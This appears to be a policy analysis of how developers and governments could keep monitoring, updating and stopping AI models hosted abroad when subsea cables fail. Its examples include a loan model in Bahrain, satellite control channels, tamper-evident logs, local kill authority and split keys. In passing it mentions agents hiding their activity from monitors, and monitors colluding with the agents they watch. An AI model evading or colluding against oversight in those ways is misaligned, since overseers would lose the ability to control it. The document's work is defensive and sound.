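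None of this is law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In August Lieu called for Congress to pass it this year (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In early October Perez still listed it as being with a House subcommittee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

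### Reaching a host abroad

International law generally lets a government enforce its orders only on its own territory, which also limits investigations of ships that damage cables. A government therefore has three main options for stopping a model hosted abroad.

A government can order a company on its own territory to stop the model, as the United States did in June. This is quick and needs no foreign government's agreement, but it works only if the company can still reach the servers.

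It can also act against use of the model within its borders. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, when a service from outside the mainland breaks them, the internet regulator notifies other agencies to take technical and other necessary measures, which presumably include blocking. Blocking does not require the foreign host's cooperation and would stay in place if a cable broke and was repaired. But it protects only people in China and leaves the model running for everyone else.

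The third option is to ask the government of the country where the servers are. This is the only one of the three that could still stop a model during a partition, because local officials can visit the building. A British regulator concerned about the loan model could phone its counterpart in Bahrain, if calls still worked. Whether Bahrain acted would depend on its law, the relationship between the two regulators, and how easily the Bahraini official could check a complaint about a system that seemed to be working.

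An AI agent may also depend on several firms in different countries, and Perez found no instrument that obliges them to cooperate on a stop. The AI Act can even move the duty to act away from the firm best able to do so. If a hospital supplier puts its own name on a high-risk system, for example, the supplier legally becomes the provider. The original provider must help the supplier comply with the Act, but the rules on that help mainly cover approving the system, not shutting it down.

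The response to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008, shows how far voluntary cooperation can go. Security companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together across borders to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Its members all wanted to stop the worm, but in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the American government, some of the companies involved might want the model to keep running.

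### Rules that do deal with outages

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies, along with the computing services they buy. These companies must have plans to keep working through a disruption, test the plans regularly and store backups. For services that support important functions, they also need a plan for leaving the supplier. Contracts must name the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data, so a bank should at least know which cables it depends on.

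The law is also stricter with foreign suppliers than the AI Act is. European supervisors designate the most important suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and oversee them directly. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial companies may no longer use its services. A subsidiary with staff and assets is easier to hold responsible than an authorised representative, although its staff may still need approval or technical help from headquarters to stop a service.

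As a last resort, national authorities can also make a bank suspend its use of a critical supplier's service if the supplier has not dealt with a risk that supervisors identified. That order goes to the bank, so it can work even when the supplier is out of contact. The law also requires financial companies to design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly to keep a problem from spreading. This might be the most useful stop function for a bank whose AI agent had started making unauthorised payments.

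The law has no specific rule on monitoring, correcting or halting an AI model during an outage. Suppose a bank's loan model runs in a region whose subsea cables fail, and the bank switches to a copy in another country, as its continuity plan requires. Customers can apply for loans again, and the bank has done what the law expects. But the first copy may still be running for other users. Anyone who later ordered the model halted would have to find and reach both copies.

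Continuity rules in other sectors have a different gap. Perez found that American rules for hospitals, power networks and banks cover emergency operations and recovery but do not require an organisation to be able to provide its services without AI. A hospital could follow the rules that apply to it and still have no substitute if a regulator ordered it to stop using its diagnostic model. The regulator would then have to choose between leaving a faulty model in use and leaving patients without a diagnosis.

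## What would keep oversight working during an outage?

Legal power to stop a model is of little use if the only way to exercise it runs through a broken cable. Carlucci and colleagues propose a safety requirement that a deployment must not create any technical or operational dependency that prevents a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. If one appears, the company would have to restore its ability to shut the system down before the system takes any more actions that affect safety.

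The requirement, written for a company's own coding agents, would also be demanding for a model hosted abroad. If only a team in London can stop a loan model in Bahrain, the model fails the requirement even while the cable works, because its oversight already depends on the cable. After a cut, the model would have to pause, much as it would when a lease expires. A bank that no longer employs loan officers also has an operational dependency on the model, because stopping the model would stop its lending.

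Most of the measures that could remove such dependencies protect only one or two of the three oversight functions.

### Separate routes

With a connection that follows a different path, overseers can still monitor, update and stop an AI system during an outage, but such a connection is expensive to build. Gulf companies are planning several routes that avoid the Red Sea, the Strait of Hormuz or both. *The Gulf's AI boom is driving the race to control the data* (Hancock, 2026) describes four.

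| Project | Path | Size | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | Overland from Jeddah through Riyadh to Oman | 1,931 km | Complete in early 2027 |
| Fibre in the Gulf (FIG) | Under the Gulf from Oman to Iraq, then overland through Turkey to Europe | Almost 2,000 km under the sea, over $500 million | Complete in late 2027 |
| SilkLink | Overland across Syria to the Mediterranean port of Tartus | 4,500 km, $800 million | First phase to start between August 2027 and February 2028 |
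| WorldLink | From the UAE under the Gulf to Iraq, then overland to Turkey | $700 million | In phases until about 2031 |

FIG avoids the Red Sea, but its subsea part passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and in August the war was keeping cable-laying ships out. The overland part has made some progress. In October, FIG's owner, the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo, signed an agreement with the Iraqi company iQ Networks for dark fibre, fibre that the customer connects to its own equipment (Lee, 2026, *New Fibre Route to Link Gulf and Europe via Iraq*). The fibre will link FIG to Turkey and Europe, according to Tanner in *OFN and iQ to create terrestrial fibre link across Iraq*. Al Shaikh (2026), in *Amid Strait of Hormuz crisis, the UAE has an opportunity*, proposes a shorter land bypass for cables across the Emirates.

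Land routes are also vulnerable. SilkLink would cross Syria, where saboteurs have cut inland lines before. But Syria stayed online when it lost the Aletar cable, so having several routes seems to matter more than having any particular one.

An attacker may also try to keep the cables broken. In April, Iran called the Hormuz cables a weak point of the region's digital economy, according to Dawn's *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026). The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two anonymous Iranian security officials, one of whom said that Iran would also try to prevent repairs. The officials gave few details, and an analyst quoted there thinks such threats are meant to make Gulf governments and American companies press Washington to avoid war.

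Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the strait, so an attack could have little global effect but still disrupt oversight of a model in Bahrain. The overseer would not have to wait for a new cable, because Bahrain already has land connections to Saudi Arabia, and renting a small amount of capacity on one of them would be enough for most oversight.

### A channel reserved for control

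An out-of-band channel, such as a satellite or microwave link, can carry stop commands, new settings and alerts. These messages need very little capacity, so the high price of satellite data hardly matters. The main costs are the equipment at both ends and the work of keeping the link secure and tested.

The best evidence for a separate channel is the failure of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers' core network early on 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) reports that the outage lasted 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. Rogers had a management network for reaching its equipment in an emergency, but heise online's *Network management for dummies* explains that this network depended on the core network that had failed.

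Rogers staff also relied on the company's own mobile and internet services, so they struggled to reach one another. According to MobileSyrup (2024), they could not see the error logs at first and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers has since built a physically separate management network and added backup connections from other companies. The review called these improvements satisfactory, but that judgment was not based on how they performed in another major failure. The outage is therefore stronger evidence that a shared channel is dangerous than that a separate one works well.

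A satellite link to a data centre in Bahrain would help an overseer during an outage only if the login system still worked. If the servers had to check each login with a control plane in Virginia that they could not reach, they might reject a valid stop command. The overseer would therefore need credentials that the data centre could check by itself, as well as reserved capacity on the satellite.

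The channel also gives attackers another way into the data centre. An attacker who stole its credentials could use any command it accepts. If it accepts only commands to report the model's status, stop the model or restore an earlier version, the attacker could interrupt the service but not take it over.

### Monitors and logs beside the model

A data centre can keep recording and checking a model's activity after losing contact with the developer. Stark and Wilkie recommend keeping the primary logs and alerts under local authority and controlling what goes to monitoring services abroad. Regulators should be able to inspect the logs, and any tampering should be detectable.

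A data centre can make tampering detectable by computing a short fingerprint of each log file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Each fingerprint also includes the previous one, so changing an old entry means recomputing all the later fingerprints. An intruder who controlled the whole data centre could do that. To guard against this, the data centre could also send a 32-byte fingerprint abroad by satellite every hour, which would total only 11 kilobytes over two weeks. After the link returned, the overseer could check whether anyone had rewritten the logs since those fingerprints were sent. The fingerprints could not show whether the entries were true when they were written.

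Automatic checks also need people to supervise them. Carlucci and colleagues say that human controllers must have access to monitoring data that automated tools have not filtered. They cite OpenAI's report that monitoring its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or about seven a day. A public service would have a different rate, but a small local team could probably review the alerts from a modest-sized service.

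Software for monitoring or restricting AI tasks may be the weak point. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, gave it their lowest readiness rating, which means that it lacks even functional prototypes. That rating seems too low for filters that screen conversations, which AI companies already use, but it is more plausible for software that has to catch a capable agent trying to hide what it is doing. Carlucci and colleagues add that companies recognise that a monitor and the agent it watches might collude if both are advanced models.

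### Someone who can disconnect the model

A local alarm is useful only if someone nearby can act on it. The overseer could agree in advance that a named person or agency in the host country may disconnect the model. Barnett and colleagues find no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres or controlling AI systems at the data-centre level. They think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down a dangerous system confined to data centres, but are unsure whether this would be possible if the system had spread to personal computers.

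The person on site may not need a login. If a normal shutdown fails, Carlucci and colleagues suggest cutting off the system's network, revoking its credentials or stopping the infrastructure it runs on. Unplugging a network cable or switching off the power also avoids some of the ways a stop command can fail. For example, the command may stop a program but not the other programs it started.

Disconnecting the network is usually the better choice because it preserves the logs and is easy to reverse. But a cloud provider may spread a model over many machines that also serve other customers, so it would have to tell the local staff which machines to disconnect, and perhaps keep the model on dedicated machines.

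Keeping someone available at all hours takes about five people working 35 hours a week, though one team could cover many models. The closest real example is still the UAE fire department, which was responding to a fire rather than a misbehaving model.

### Deciding before the crisis

Stark and Wilkie use the term "management sovereignty" for the ability to govern, operate, evidence and recover a service during disruption, even if it relies on foreign suppliers. For the loan model in Bahrain, governing means deciding whether to keep using it to judge applications, and operating means being able to change or halt it. Evidencing means having records of its decisions, and recovering means restoring a service that people can trust.

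Stark and Wilkie compared this idea with existing cloud frameworks, including France's SecNumCloud, Germany's C5 and Britain's cloud security principles. The frameworks are strong on audits and record-keeping in normal conditions. But they give little guidance on who makes decisions in a cross-border crisis, such as whether to move a service to another country or approve emergency access.

Their list of frameworks leaves out the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, but that law does not settle who may halt the model itself, so their criticism still applies.

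The developer, the cloud host and the host government could agree in advance on what counts as lost contact, who may stop the model, what evidence that person needs, and who may restart it. The International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience's *Working Group 1 Recommendations* offer an example from the cable industry. They call for contact lists that work at any hour, agreed steps for escalating a problem, notification templates and regular joint exercises.

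Such agreements mostly take staff time, and some evidence suggests that preparation saves time later. The quick repair near Shantou relied on vessels the company had arranged in advance, while most of the hours Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5 probably went into deciding how to comply. An agreement could allow much of that work to be done before an outage, although a rule written months earlier might not suit the actual emergency.

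### Hosting the model at home

A developer could also keep the model in its own country and serve the Gulf from there. As in layout (a), the developer would keep all three oversight functions even if the cables failed, and it would not need a foreign official's help. The model would also be out of range of drones in the Gulf. A senior Iranian official, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened data centres and AI facilities there in October.

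Customers would lose access to the model in a partition, and data residency rules might prevent many of them from using it at all. Ooredoo's chief executive told Hancock that local demand for data centres remains very strong for this reason, despite the strikes. Ooredoo has a data centre business, so it has an interest in saying this.

A system's overseers can also be in different countries. Moving the loan model from Bahrain to London would help the developer's safety team but make the model harder for a Bahraini regulator to inspect.

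### Two weeks without the Gulf cables

Suppose a London developer's loan model runs in Bahrain, and Bahrain loses its subsea links for two weeks. On the morning the links fail, an update has already made the model reject every applicant from one district. The bank using the model receives 20 applications a day from that district and would normally approve half, so the model wrongly rejects about ten people a day. Two days later, the developer finds the fault by testing its own copy of the model.

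If the land connection to Saudi Arabia still works, the developer can probably still fix the problem. Even if the bank receives 200 applications a day in total, their text would come to less than two megabytes, which a badly congested link could carry. The next table also covers failure of the land connection. Unless otherwise noted, each measure is the only one in place.

| Arrangement | When the wrongful rejections stop | People wrongly rejected |
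|---|---|---|
| Land connection survives | Day 2 | 20 |
| No connection and no preparation | Day 14 | 140 |
| Reserved satellite channel | Day 2 | 20 |
| Local monitor, but nobody who may stop the model | Day 14 | 140 |
| Local official who may stop the model, but no monitor | Day 14 | 140 |
| Local monitor and an official who may stop the model | Day 1 | 10 |
| Agreement that bank staff take over after three days without contact | Day 3 | 30 |
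| Seven-day lease, renewed just before the break | Day 7 | 70 |
| Model hosted in London | At once | 0 |

Together, the monitor and the official stop the model before the developer knows about the fault, which neither could do alone. If the bank normally approves half of the applicants, the chance of 20 rejections in a row is about one in a million, so the monitor could raise an alarm after a day. But it would have to compare approval rates between districts, and would miss the problem if it looked only for abusive requests.

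Hosting in London prevents the wrongful rejections, but only because the bank loses the model, leaving staff to handle 2,800 applications in two weeks. If the data centre had kept the previous version, the developer could use a satellite channel to restore it with a short command instead of stopping the model, and the bank could go on using that version. Storing a second copy of the weights is easier than sending them again, and it preserves part of the developer's ability to update the model during an outage.

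Two weeks is also optimistic for a war, since recent repairs in the Red Sea took months. With no preparation, the model would wrongly reject 1,500 people in a 150-day partition, but still only 20 with a working satellite channel.

A strike on the data centre could destroy the monitor, the logs and the satellite equipment along with the model. A copy of the logs in a second building in Bahrain would help, though one attack could hit both buildings. A copy in another country would be safer, but it might break the data residency rules and would not include anything recorded after the link failed.

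### More control for the host state

Local monitors and keys keep oversight working during a partition, but they also create more places to attack and give the host state more power. The size of both increases depends on the function the monitors and keys serve.

An agreement changes the power to stop a model the least, because a government can already cut the electricity to a building on its territory. The agreement mostly sets rules for using that power. The government could still abuse the arrangement by switching off a service because it dislikes the answers.

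Local monitoring gives the host state more information, because the logs may include users' conversations. Officials could search the logs for critics of the government, and an intruder would have another copy to steal. The developer could reduce the risk by letting local staff see only flagged conversations, but the staff would then be less able to catch conversations the filter should have flagged.

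Keys for updating the model are the most dangerous to share. Whoever holds them might be able to remove the model's safeguards or, with enough access, copy the weights. A developer might therefore let local staff restore an earlier version but not install a new one.

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, in the German state of Brandenburg, is a large-scale example of local control. AWS says it designed this cloud to run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. According to AWS's *Design approach*, the cloud has its own login, billing and address systems and a separate security centre, and only staff in the EU can operate it. The Stack reports that authorised staff who live in the EU will have independent access to a copy of the source code, so they could maintain the cloud if they lost contact with the United States.

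These are descriptions of a design, and a long partition would be a much harder test. The independence also has drawbacks, since customers need separate accounts and staff in Germany would lose the help of AWS's specialists elsewhere during a partition.

Some Europeans worry that the separation does not go far enough. InfoQ (2026) quotes Sebastian Vogelsang asking what would prevent AWS or the American government from disabling the cloud remotely. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the cloud's only tie to the United States is corporate ownership. The same separation could be a disadvantage for an American developer, because only people in Europe could stop a dangerous model running there during a partition.

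Stark and Wilkie acknowledge that local control makes systems more complex and can slow the response to an incident. They recommend the strictest controls only for the most sensitive services. An agent that can open circuit breakers might need its own satellite link and a team on call, but a chatbot for tourists probably doesn't.

The developer and the host government could also split control, so that either can stop the model but both must agree to restart or change it. Someone who stole one side's keys could then interrupt the service but not alter the model. However, if one side stopped it by mistake during a partition, the model would stay off until the two sides could talk again. A bank could fall back on its loan officers, but a hospital that depended on the model might not cope.
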